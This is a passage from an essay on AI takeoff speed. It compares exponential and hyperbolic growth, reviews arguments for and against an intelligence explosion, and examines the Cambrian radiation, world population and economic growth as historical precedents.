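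The widest loop is therefore the most likely to grow faster than exponentially, but also the slowest to start. Forethought describes a "gradual" scenario in which software and chip design aren't enough and acceleration requires factories too. AI progress then starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and takes a long time to become extremely fast. In its "bumpy" scenario, a software explosion rapidly produces a roughly thousandfold gain, equal to about three years of progress at the tenfold-a-year trend. Progress then slows down, and the slower loops drive it later.

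### Surprise

Some people expect AI to overtake humanity before anyone has noticed that it is close, and their favourite evidence comes from games. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the example of Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

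We can't tell from that history whether the programs made a jump. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose the weakest and strongest professionals were 1,000 points apart, and programs gained a steady 1,000 points a year. A program level with the weakest professional would beat the strongest in about three games out of a thousand. A year later it would be level with the strongest, and a year after that it would almost never lose to anybody. Someone who looked only at matches against the champion would see programs lose for years and then win almost every game, even though their ratings rose in a straight line that could have been used to predict when this would happen.

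A smooth curve of any shape gives that second observer some warning. The argument from surprise applies to people who are paying attention only if AI makes a real jump or something hides its approach, such as a test that records nothing until a system is nearly good enough or a feedback loop that does little until it passes a critical point. Growth that is faster than exponential gives less warning than an exponential that starts at the same pace, but it isn't enough on its own to support the argument.

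The public may also see jumps where a laboratory sees steady growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that faster research would widen the gap in ability between one released model and the next, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Suppose two companies both make exponential progress and release a new system every six months. If one company's best system doubled in ability every month, each release would be 64 times as capable as the last and would be likely to shock customers. If the other's doubled every year, each release would be about 41% more capable and would be unlikely to shock them.

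### How long a thousandfold gain takes

A gain of about a thousandfold is ten doublings, whatever the growth curve. This makes it easy to compare curves of different shapes.

| Length of the doublings | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day each | 10 days | never |
| 1 month each | 10 months | never |
| 2 years, then each half as long as the last | just under 4 years | 4 years |
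| 2 years, then each 5% shorter than the last | about 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 years each | 20 years | never |

The two fastest processes in the table are exponential. The next two are hyperbolic, and the slower of them is closer in speed to the ordinary exponential in the bottom row than to anything people call an explosion. Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore doesn't determine whether it is fast.

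A hyperbolic curve eventually overtakes every exponential, but this can happen very late. If a quantity grows along a smooth hyperbola, with a first doubling that takes two years and each later doubling taking half as long as the one before, it reaches infinity after four years. An exponential that doubles every month grows about 280 trillionfold in that time, and it stays ahead of the hyperbola until the last half a millionth of a second.

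The same point holds, with less extreme numbers, in Bostrom's hyperbolic model of an intelligence explosion. As *Against the singularity hypothesis* summarises it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. An exponential that doubles every month reaches a thousandfold in about 10 months, almost eight months earlier.

The shape of the growth curve matters much more when the curves being compared start at the same speed. Effective training compute now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that doubling time stays constant, the next thousandfold gain takes three years. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, it takes about two years and five months. If each is half as long as the last, it takes just over seven months. So a forecaster who knows today's growth rate and wants to know how soon something will happen has a practical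 reason to ask whether that rate will rise. The forecaster also needs to know by how much, because "faster than exponential" describes both of the last two cases.

### The camps don't divide by shape

People who expect a slow takeoff can also believe in faster-than-exponential growth. In Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. He expects the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. Growth is faster than exponential when doubling times keep shrinking in this way.

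The simplest path that fits has doublings of eight years, four years, two years and one year. Output grows 16-fold in those 15 years, and if the pattern continued, output would become infinite one year later. This is the same hyperbolic curve as Yudkowsky's series, with a longer first doubling. Christiano wrote that an intelligence explosion seemed very likely to him.

Now suppose that world output grows by 3% a year, then abruptly starts doubling every year and continues at that rate. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, because there is no four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. Yet growth is exponential both before and after the switch, whereas the slow takeoff in the previous example was hyperbolic.

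Hanson's takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition if the economy moved within a few months from doubling every two decades to doubling every month, even though people put Hanson in the slow camp. For the takeoff to count as slow, the economy would have to grow at about 19% a year for several years in between.

Christiano thought the real disagreement was about the time before anyone builds very powerful AI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, so the final steps would happen in an economy that was already changing very fast. People in the fast camp tend to think that weaker systems will be much less useful because they lack something important, and that the world will look fairly ordinary until shortly before very powerful AI is built. Evidence about the economic value of today's AI does much more to settle this dispute than evidence that progress is faster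 than exponential, which both sides expect.

### Faster without a change of shape

Ord adds that AI progress could become dangerous without singular or faster-than-exponential growth. Suppose AI progress would have followed some curve, A(t), with human researchers alone. If AI assistance makes everything happen ten times as fast, the curve becomes A(10t), and each year brings a decade's worth of progress. This only squeezes the time axis, so an exponential stays exponential, and an S-curve levels off at the same ceiling in a tenth of the time.

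If growth becomes ten times faster, a quantity that used to double every two years grows a thousandfold in two years instead of twenty. Ord worries that work on making AI safe, and decisions by companies and governments, wouldn't speed up to match. He also expects a wider gap between the leader and its rivals, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. A company three months behind the leader would have to multiply its system's ability by 2.4 to catch up, compared with an improvement of about 9% at the old speed.

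MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

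If every process in history, including human thought, sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and would face more pressure to act quickly. They think that superintelligent advisers might help, but that human brains and institutional timetables would still slow decisions down.

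This argument for worrying about takeoff rests on the ratio between the speed of technological change and the speed at which people can respond. A single increase in technology's growth rate is enough to raise that ratio tenfold. The danger would be greater if the growth rate kept rising, because institutions that had adapted to one pace would soon face a faster one, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't depend on this.

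### Thorstad's objection to sustained acceleration

David Thorstad's objection bears most directly on self-accelerating research. He takes the singularity hypothesis to require a sustained period of accelerating growth, lasting until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He gives five reasons for doubt:

- The claim is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence.
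- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation, and in the 2000s fewer than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process.
- Growth runs into physical limits.
- Large increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in what computers can do.

Thorstad allows that an intelligence explosion is possible despite these obstacles, but he concludes that its advocates need to give strong arguments for expecting growth to overcome them, and that the best-known arguments fall short. Chalmers, for instance, compares Alan Turing with an average person to support the idea that better designers produce proportionately better machines. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made.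 It can't show that the same returns would continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

That is a reasonable demand of anyone who forecasts a long run of shrinking doubling times, but it has less force against the other arguments. Thorstad says that exponential growth is often too slow to count as an intelligence explosion. His examples are growth of 2% a year, which takes almost 350 years to bring a thousandfold gain, and a doubling every two years, which takes twenty. Both figures are right, but the growth is slow because he chose slow rates. At one doubling a month, a thousandfold gain takes ten months.

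His fifth doubt does apply to the argument from present trends. He notes that transistor counts rose about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites findings that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Anyone who extrapolates from growth in compute therefore has to explain how much the next thousandfold increase will improve performance.

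However, the evidence from games is weaker than it looks. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. Chess programs that gain rating points at a steady rate are improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one. This objection doesn't necessarily apply to weather forecasts or oil reservoirs.

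Thorstad deliberately does not criticize Hanson's kind of argument. In a footnote, he separates his target from weaker economic claims that he thinks are contentious but worth serious consideration. He was more explicit in the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024), an outline of the paper, after Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most jobs and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers, even when ideas get harder to find. Sevilla added that weaker assumptions could still give growth up to ten times as fast as in today's leading economies.

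Thorstad answered that people should not confuse "accelerating" growth, in which the rate keeps rising, with "accelerated" growth, in which it has jumped to a higher level. He said that growth of 10% a year is exponential, whereas the singularity hypothesis is a claim about acceleration. His objections to self-accelerating research therefore don't rule out a single rise in the growth rate. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, suggested defining the singularity hypothesis as the prediction that the economy will grow more than tenfold within a decade. Constant growth of 26% a year would be enough, so a person could accept everything in Thorstad's paper and still believe in a singularity of this kind.

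To show how bottlenecks work, he observes that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. That limit rules out an endless explosion, but it still allows the tenfold speed-up that worries Ord, which would shorten the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours.

Bostrom suggested that one clever insight about software might produce superintelligence in a single leap. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but says Bostrom offers no evidence for it, and he thinks the abilities that sometimes appear abruptly in larger models aren't yet evidence for it either. Claims about growth rates can't answer this objection because it concerns a single jump rather than a rate of growth.

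Thorstad concludes that catastrophe is harder to argue for without the singularity hypothesis, partly because slower progress gives people more time to learn and react. But rejecting the hypothesis doesn't guarantee slow progress, since rapid exponential growth would also leave people little time. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to philosophers' recent criticism, judges the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

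### Organisations that change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt a different step. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. But because people and organisations have to change too, they deny that society will change at the same pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had already set out an alternative to visions of superintelligence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), counting even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

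Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. If AI cuts discovery to an afternoon, patients still wait seven years. Whether the AI improved exponentially or hyperbolically makes no difference, because faster discovery can save at most three years. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such bottlenecks as fixed, and ask whether computer simulation, for example, could speed up testing.

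They can therefore accept present trends as a guide to what AI will be able to do, but not to what the world will look like. Their objection is more serious for Hanson, whose forecast covers the whole economy. An economy can't double every month if it has to wait years for permits, trials and court decisions. Hanson could reply that emulated managers and regulators would work at the speed of their computers, but somebody would first have to let them take over those jobs.

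This objection largely doesn't apply to self-accelerating research, because a company can change its own software without waiting for society to reorganise. For this case, Kapoor and colleagues separately argue that AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers is increasingly ahead of its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve. The results are evidence about when AI could take over research, but they don't show how growth would behave afterwards.

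Slow organisations are less reassuring if the danger arrives before the technology is widely used. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Kapoor and colleagues that institutions move more slowly than technology, but see this as a reason for alarm. The two views are compatible. A regulator who takes five years to approve a new drug delays its benefits by five years, but doesn't delay someone who uses AI to design a weapon and never asks for approval. The regulator may also delay the defence against that weapon. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this in their proposals, since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks.

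## The Cambrian radiation as a precedent

The Cambrian explosion is the appearance of most major animal groups in the fossil record within a fairly short stretch of geological time. The University of Adelaide's *Biologists measure evolution's Big Bang* (2013) dates it to between 540 and 520 million years ago. Biologists call such an event a radiation because one ancestral stock branches into many. Palaeontologists have argued about the Cambrian explosion much as people now argue about an intelligence explosion. Some think it was ordinary exponential growth whose steep part happens to fall in the Cambrian, while others think evolution itself sped up.

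The broadest of these groups are phyla, such as arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) and molluscs. When the evolutionary biologist Jeffrey Levinton reviewed the evidence in *Genetics, Paleontology, and Macroevolution*, bryozoans, which are tiny colonial animals, were the only readily fossilised phylum that nobody had found in Cambrian rocks.

### How the dates changed

Charles Darwin thought the earliest known trilobites, which are extinct arthropods, must have had a long line of ancestors whose fossils were missing. As Levinton recounts, a century of searching failed to find those fossils. In 1948 the palaeontologist Preston Cloud suggested that animals might have diversified almost as suddenly as their fossils appear. Twenty years later he dismissed all the supposed older animal fossils as algae, marks in the sediment or other misidentified objects.

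In the 1970s some palaeontologists put the start of the Cambrian at about 600 million years ago. Uranium dating of volcanic rocks from Siberia later gave 544 million, and *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses about 538.8 million. According to Levinton, the first stage of the Cambrian lasted at least 10 million years, but the next two, in which most phyla first appear, took only 5 to 10 million years together. He doesn't think that speed shows much, because biologists have no theory of how quickly phyla can evolve, and he doesn't rule out even a million years.

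Better dating shortened the explosion, but a finer division of the rocks made it look less abrupt. Geologists had often been able to date a fossil only to the "Lower Cambrian", so everything in those rocks seemed to appear at once. Soviet geologists then split the Lower Cambrian into four stages. Suppose the number of groups doubles every 5 million years. Someone who can date fossils only to the nearest 20 million years sees a 16-fold jump from one interval to the next, even though the growth was gradual.

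*Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* (Budd and Mann, 2020) describes a sequence that begins well before the Cambrian, in the Ediacaran period. In the table, bilaterians are animals with a left and a right side, such as worms, insects and people.

| Million years ago | Oldest fossil evidence |
|---|---|
| 571 | Frond-shaped organisms that were probably animals |
| 566 | Trails left by animals with muscles |
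| about 556 | Trails that look like the work of bilaterians |
| about 546 | Burrows made by close relatives, or early members, of the living bilaterian groups |
| about 535 | Members of the branch that includes arthropods and molluscs |

These groups are nested, so each should be older than the next, and the fossils appear in that order. Budd and Mann simulated what would happen if each group entered the fossil record after a random delay from when it evolved. If the average delay was more than about 10 million years, the groups were very unlikely to appear in the right order. With extremely long delays, the order would be random, and five groups would fall in the right order about once in 120 attempts. Budd and Mann also doubt that large bilaterians could have lived for tens of millions of years without leaving trails and burrows.

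Genes provide a separate set of dates. Mutations build up over time, so the genetic difference between two living species indicates roughly how long ago their ancestors separated. For years these "molecular clocks" put the first animals before the Ediacaran, long before any undisputed animal fossil. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) recalibrated the clocks with redated fossils and moved the estimated origin of animals into the early Ediacaran. A later review, *The evolution of reproduction in Ediacaran–Cambrian metazoans*, gives the 2024 study's average estimate as 613 to 593 million years ago, which is 20 to 40 million years before the oldest fossils in the table.

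Errors in molecular clock dating may explain part of the remaining gap. Budd and Mann found in simulations that one common method overestimates the age of unusually successful groups. If a group began 545 million years ago and grew to twice its expected size, the method would date its origin to about 625 million years ago.

### Sepkoski's exponential

In 1978 the palaeontologist John Sepkoski, in *A kinetic model of Phanerozoic taxonomic diversity I. Analysis of marine orders*, proposed that the Cambrian explosion needed no special cause beyond the first appearance of animals. He counted orders, which rank well below phyla (beetles are one order). If every existing order has the same chance of giving rise to a new one in any million years, new orders appear in proportion to the number that already exist, and the total grows exponentially. Sepkoski found that exponential growth adequately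 described the "explosive" rise in animal orders around the start of the Cambrian.

The growth had to slow as the seas filled up. Sepkoski assumed that, as orders become more numerous, each is less likely to produce a new one and more likely to die out. If D is the number of orders, the growth rate is

growth rate = (a − bD) − (c + dD)

The first bracket is the rate at which each order produces new ones, and the second is the rate at which orders die out. The number of orders levels off when the two rates are equal, at D = (a − c)/(b + d). With invented values of 0.2 for a, 0.05 for c, 0.001 for b and 0.0005 for d, the number at first doubles about every 4.6 million years and eventually settles at 100.

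This is a logistic curve, and Sepkoski found it remarkably consistent with the history of marine orders from the Cambrian to the present. As he had assumed, new orders appeared more slowly when there were already many, but he saw no such clear pattern to support his other assumption, about extinctions.

A colony of bacteria grows in the same way. It seems to explode late on, but its first cell divided as quickly as any later one, so the better question is how that cell got into the dish. By the same reasoning, the Cambrian radiation needs no explanation, and the puzzle is why animals took about four billion years to appear on Earth.

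In Tyler's account, intelligence likewise grows steadily from an early start, with no later point at which an explosion begins. But people who think explosions begin at a threshold could also accept Sepkoski's model, by treating the appearance of the first animals as the threshold.

A 1975 count of fossil genera provided some further support. It included more than 400 groups that arose and died out after the explosion. On average, they were most diverse almost exactly halfway through their existence, as one would expect if genera appeared as fast as they went extinct. Groups that arose during the explosion tended to peak earlier, since they began in a time of rapid growth and declined in a time of stability. This is good evidence that diversity rose and then levelled off, but any steep rise followed by a plateau would produce the same pattern, whether or not the rise was exponential.

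The fossil dates are also too uncertain to settle that question. Suppose the number of orders grew from 1 to 64 in 30 million years. If growth were exponential, the number would double every 5 million years. If the first doubling took 6.4 million years and each later one was 10% shorter than the one before, growth would be hyperbolic and the number would still reach 64 on almost the same date. The two curves never differ by more than about 2.5 million years, while Budd and Mann allow errors of up to 10 million years in the date when a group arose. So Sepkoski showed that exponential growth is enough to explain the counts, but the counts can't rule out faster growth.

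His count of orders has another problem. Levinton explains that palaeontologists used to give an odd-looking early fossil a high rank of its own. By the late 1970s they had named 21 classes of echinoderms, the phylum that includes starfish and sea urchins, although only five are alive today. *Hallucigenia*, a worm-like animal with seven pairs of spines, looked unlike anything else when Simon Conway Morris described it in 1977, but biologists later placed it among the relatives of living velvet worms. If ten early species each get their own order, while a thousand later species are placed in existing orders, the count of orders rises too steeply at the start and too slowly afterwards.

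### Evidence that evolution sped up

Sepkoski's model describes how many groups there are, but not how much each one changes. If the Cambrian explosion was only an increase in the number of groups, the average Cambrian lineage should have evolved no faster than later ones.

Lee, Soubrier and Edgecombe (2013), in *Rates of phenotypic and genomic evolution during the Cambrian explosion*, tested this on arthropods. They compared the anatomy and genes of different species, estimated which branches of the family tree the differences arose on, and divided the amount of change on each branch by its duration. During the explosion, anatomy changed about 4 times as fast as it did afterwards, and genes about 5.5 times as fast. Assuming that arthropods originated 650 million years ago instead of 542 million made little difference. The fastest rates were still within what natural selection can achieve,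 but it was unusual for so many lineages to evolve quickly at once.

Budd and Mann are less sure that this reflects a change in how evolution worked, because biologists study the groups that did well. In one of their simulations, each species has a 0.544 chance per million years of splitting in two and a 0.5 chance of dying out. These rates never change, and on average the number of species doubles only about every 16 million years. Most groups that start with one species soon disappear. By the standard formula for such processes, only about 8% survive indefinitely, compared with 57% of groups that start with ten species.

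The survivors are mostly groups that had a lucky start. With the same rates, the first species of a group that will survive splits after about a million years on average, so the group initially grows at about 24 times its long-run rate. A biologist who looked only at survivors would see an early explosion in nearly every group, even though the chances of splitting and dying out were constant.

Arthropods are the most successful phylum, so treating them as typical is risky. Budd and Mann noticed that, in the data of Lee and colleagues, the amount of change per new branch of the tree stayed about the same, so the rate of evolution fell as new branches became rarer. An unknown biological process might link the rates of evolution and branching, but the link might also come from the way the software spreads changes over the tree. Budd and Mann still conclude from the fossils that the Cambrian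 radiation really happened, but they doubt whether it needs a special cause.

Guo and colleagues studied animals in general, using 203 genes and 2,232 anatomical traits from 16 phyla. They found that both genetic and anatomical change sped up during the Ediacaran. Genetic change peaked in the middle of the Ediacaran, and anatomical change peaked around its end and the very beginning of the Cambrian. Peak rates were generally about ten times the background level. The timing of the anatomical peak was robust to three rival sets of dates, but the timing of the genetic peak was less certain. Arthropods had the highest rate of anatomical change, which supports Lee and colleagues' finding but also suggests that arthropods are unusual.

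Guo and colleagues conclude that there was no specifically Cambrian explosion in the rate of evolution. They describe an Ediacaran explosion of new traits, followed by explosions of ecology and diversity around the start of the Cambrian. They have no confidence in the slowdown that their method shows afterwards. Biologists choose species for these studies to sort out the oldest branches, so the later branches are few and long. Averaging over a long branch hides any bursts within it.

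This is evidence against the pure short-window view, because it suggests that lineages changed faster as well as becoming more numerous. But it isn't evidence for unlimited acceleration, since a tenfold increase is only about 3.3 doublings, spread over tens of millions of years. That looks much more like the single rise in the growth rate that Hanson expects for the economy than like a series of ever-shorter doublings.

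### More species and more body plans

The number of species and the range of body plans can follow different curves. A single early worm species with the beginnings of a shell may add a new body plan, while a million beetle species add hardly any. Since nearly every phylum that fossilises well had appeared by the end of the Cambrian, the range of body plans must have grown very quickly at first and very little since. Species kept multiplying within those body plans. The huge diversification of insects, for example, came long after arthropods first appeared.

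Trilobites appear abruptly in the fossil record about 521 million years ago, already diverse and different from one region to another. Paterson, Edgecombe and Lee studied how fast they evolved in *Trilobite evolutionary rates constrain the duration of the Cambrian explosion*. As Guo and colleagues summarise the study, trilobites were by then evolving at close to their later, ordinary rate. If so, their burst of anatomical change was nearly over before their first known fossils.

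Different kinds of trait also changed at different times. In the analysis by Guo and colleagues, the evolution of developmental and reproductive traits sped up first, and feeding traits evolved fastest at the end of the Ediacaran. The ecological changes that biologists associate with feeding and movement, such as burrowing animals churning the sea floor, came later, in the Cambrian. A delay makes sense, because animals have to evolve the ability to burrow before they can change the sea floor.

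Whether the Cambrian explosion was exponential depends on the measure. An exponential that levels off fits the number of orders well. The rate of anatomical change rose about tenfold before the Cambrian had properly begun. The number of body plans grew fastest near the beginning and then almost stopped, so even the first part of that curve may never have looked exponential. Anyone who cites the Cambrian as a precedent for AI has to say which measure they mean.

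### Brain size since the Cambrian

According to Moravec, the largest nervous systems have doubled in size every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, which he dates to 550 million years ago. Tyler's *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes this figure and also cites a chart of brain size from one of Hanson's talks, based on data from the brain researcher Harry Jerison.

Moravec's rate of one doubling every 15 million years gives about 37 doublings over 550 million years, or a 100-billion-fold increase. An African elephant has about 260 billion neurons, so at that rate the largest nervous system at the start would have had two or three. The real number must have been higher, since Cambrian seas soon contained large predators with good eyes. If the largest Cambrian brain had about as many neurons as a fruit fly's, or 140,000, the average doubling time was about 26 million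 years.

That correction matters less than the fact that we can't tell from an average whether growth was exponential, because any two points give a doubling time, whatever happened between them. To test for a constant rate, we would need measurements from many dates. Researchers usually measure a fossil brain by the space inside the skull, but the earliest animals had no skulls. A few Cambrian fossils preserve traces of nerves, though nobody can count the neurons in them.

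Moravec's measure also tracks the largest brain size, which belongs to different kinds of animal at different times. This maximum can rise even if brains have no tendency to get bigger. If brain sizes rose and fell at random in each lineage, the largest would still tend to increase as the number of lineages grew. The maximum also depends on body size, which is why an elephant ranks above a person in this series.

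Tyler's argument requires growth that feeds on itself. He dates the explosion from the first brains because a brain lets an animal try out an action in its head before risking it, and he thinks the explosion accelerated when animals began to use intelligence in choosing mates. This is a possible feedback loop, since clever animals that prefer clever mates will tend to have clever offspring. But an increase over time in the largest brain size doesn't show that this loop occurred.

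### Oxygen, eyes and other triggers

Other writers on AI treat the Cambrian radiation as an example of a sudden change after a long preparation, and some call it the first intelligence explosion on Earth. The usual explanation combines oxygen, which allowed animals to use much more energy, with genes that switch whole sets of other genes on and off, which allowed evolution to rearrange large parts of a body without starting again. Eyes and predators then made use of both. Computing power can be compared to oxygen, reusable software to the genes, and, in robotics, machine vision to the eye.

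Developmental traits did change early, as this account requires, but oxygen is less convincing as a trigger. Levinton notes that it may have reached about 1% of its present level at least two billion years ago, enough for animals, though not large ones. Oxygen may have been necessary, but someone who knew only its level could have predicted the explosion more than a billion years too soon. Someone who forecasts AI takeoff from abundant computing power alone could make the same mistake.

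The evidence for a Cambrian explosion is weakest for brains. Guo and colleagues examined 299 traits of the nervous system and the senses, partly to test the idea of a Cambrian "information revolution". These traits, along with those for movement, showed the smallest and slowest rise. The highest rates were on a few short branches, where estimates are least reliable. Nervous systems certainly became more elaborate, but the evidence doesn't show that they, rather than something else, caused the other changes.

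Predators may explain why so many new body plans appeared. An animal that only has to filter food from the water has a few good designs available. If it must also avoid being eaten, it can grow spines, burrow, swim away or live somewhere unpleasant. Each choice interferes with feeding in a different way, so many compromises work about equally well. This explains the increase in variety, but animals can become more varied without becoming more capable. Similarly, cheap and capable AI could lead companies to produce thousands of new kinds of robot without bringing the next generation of AI any sooner.

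The Cambrian radiation is also no guide to how long an AI takeoff would last. Twenty million years is short compared with the age of the Earth, but it is 20 million generations for animals that breed once a year. AI developers who trained a new model every three months would need five million years to produce that many generations of models.

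## What economic history shows

Economic growth is a closer precedent for an AI takeoff than the evolution of animals, because it comes from people inventing things and building on earlier inventions. Growth has also sped up enormously. The table shows the average doubling time of world population in each period, calculated from estimates by the economist Brad DeLong (1998).

| Period | World population | Average doubling time |
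|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million to 170 million | about 1,850 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 170 million to 425 million | about 1,130 years |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 million to 720 million | about 330 years |
| 1750 to 1950 | 720 million to 2.5 billion | about 110 years |
| 1950 to 2000 | 2.5 billion to 6 billion | about 40 years |

A single exponential can't produce these figures, but more than one kind of growth can. Growth may have been roughly hyperbolic, with the doubling time shrinking continuously as the population grew. Or the doubling time may have stayed constant for thousands of years at a time, falling when people took up farming and again when they industrialised. Some writers instead emphasise how gradual industrialisation was. Each reading leads to a different expectation about AI.

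### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation for hyperbolic growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). When someone invents a better plough, everyone else can copy it. A larger population therefore has more inventors, and each invention benefits more people. For most of history, better technology also increased the population, because families with more food had more surviving children, and the larger population then produced more inventions.

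A short calculation shows why this loop produces hyperbolic growth. Let A be the level of technology and P the population, working a fixed area of land. Total output is

output = A × P^a

where a is below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Suppose output per person stays at the level people need to survive. Then a 1% improvement in technology raises the population by 1/(1 − a) per cent. If each person is equally likely to have an idea, and each idea improves technology by the same percentage, technology's growth rate is proportional to P. The population's growth rate is then proportional to P as well:

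growth rate of population = constant × P

Twice as many people grow twice as fast, which is the power-law model with p = 2.

Kremer checked this against population estimates going back a million years. In one version, covering the years up to 1960, the growth rate rose with population to the power of 1.22, plus or minus about 0.1.

Kremer also used a test that doesn't depend on the shape of a single long-run growth curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Europe, Asia and Africa. He found that the societies that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. The evidence is useful, but it comes from a handful of cases, and the largest region may also have had the best crops and animals to domesticate.

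### The formula that reached infinity in November 2026

Kremer was not the first to fit a hyperbola to world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates covering the years from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued that most species compete harder as they become more crowded, but that people can communicate and so join forces against nature. Their best-fitting formula was

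population = 179 billion / (years left until mid-November 2026)^0.99

Since the power is close to 1, this is nearly the same as dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. The formula typically differed from their estimates by about 7%. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used this method to predict the end date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

In the formula, the population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), von Foerster didn't really believe that the population would become infinite, and used the equation to get people's attention. He and his colleagues wanted governments to bring birth rates down.

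The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population in the formula | Actual population | Growth rate in the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
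| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

For more than thirty years, the forecast looked too low. Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the end date. It then fell behind for good, and about 8.3 billion people were alive on the end date, 13 November 2026.

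The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction about twenty years before the population did. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and dropped below the formula's rate in the 1970s. Anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the hyperbola still fitted well long after growth had stopped accelerating. The formula fitted roughly nineteen centuries of estimates but held for only one more doubling of the population.

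The growth rate fell because people had fewer children. The average number of births per woman halved, from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Birth rates generally fell as countries got richer. One common account is that better technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online recalculation of the forecast, suggests instead that the formula failed because it left out finite resources. That would be a good explanation if hunger had stopped the growth, but the fall in birth rates came with rising wealth.

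Kremer's loop had therefore broken. People still had ideas, and ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer led to more people. A hyperbolic process can stop accelerating in this way even when it is far from any physical limit.

### Roodman's curve and the missing link

World output didn't slow down as much as population, because people became richer as well as more numerous. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore fitted a curve to output. In simplified form, his equation is

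growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s sets the pace and δ allows for wear and loss. B is the growth power minus one, so growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0.

Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated each deviation from it as a separate error. In Roodman's model, shocks carry forward, so if a plague delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, everything that depends on the wheel also comes later. The model can then assign a probability to each possible history.

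Roodman's preferred value of B, based on estimates of output from 10,000 BC to 2019, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicts from the previous figure. If the model is extended into the future, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047.

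The misses follow a pattern, though. Output was higher than expected in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further behind. The projected date of infinite output has also moved later. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median was 2031, and adding 19 more years of data moved it to 2047. A smooth hyperbola with his value of B, reaching infinity in 2047, would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. The world economy had actually taken 19 years to double, which is 3.7% a year.

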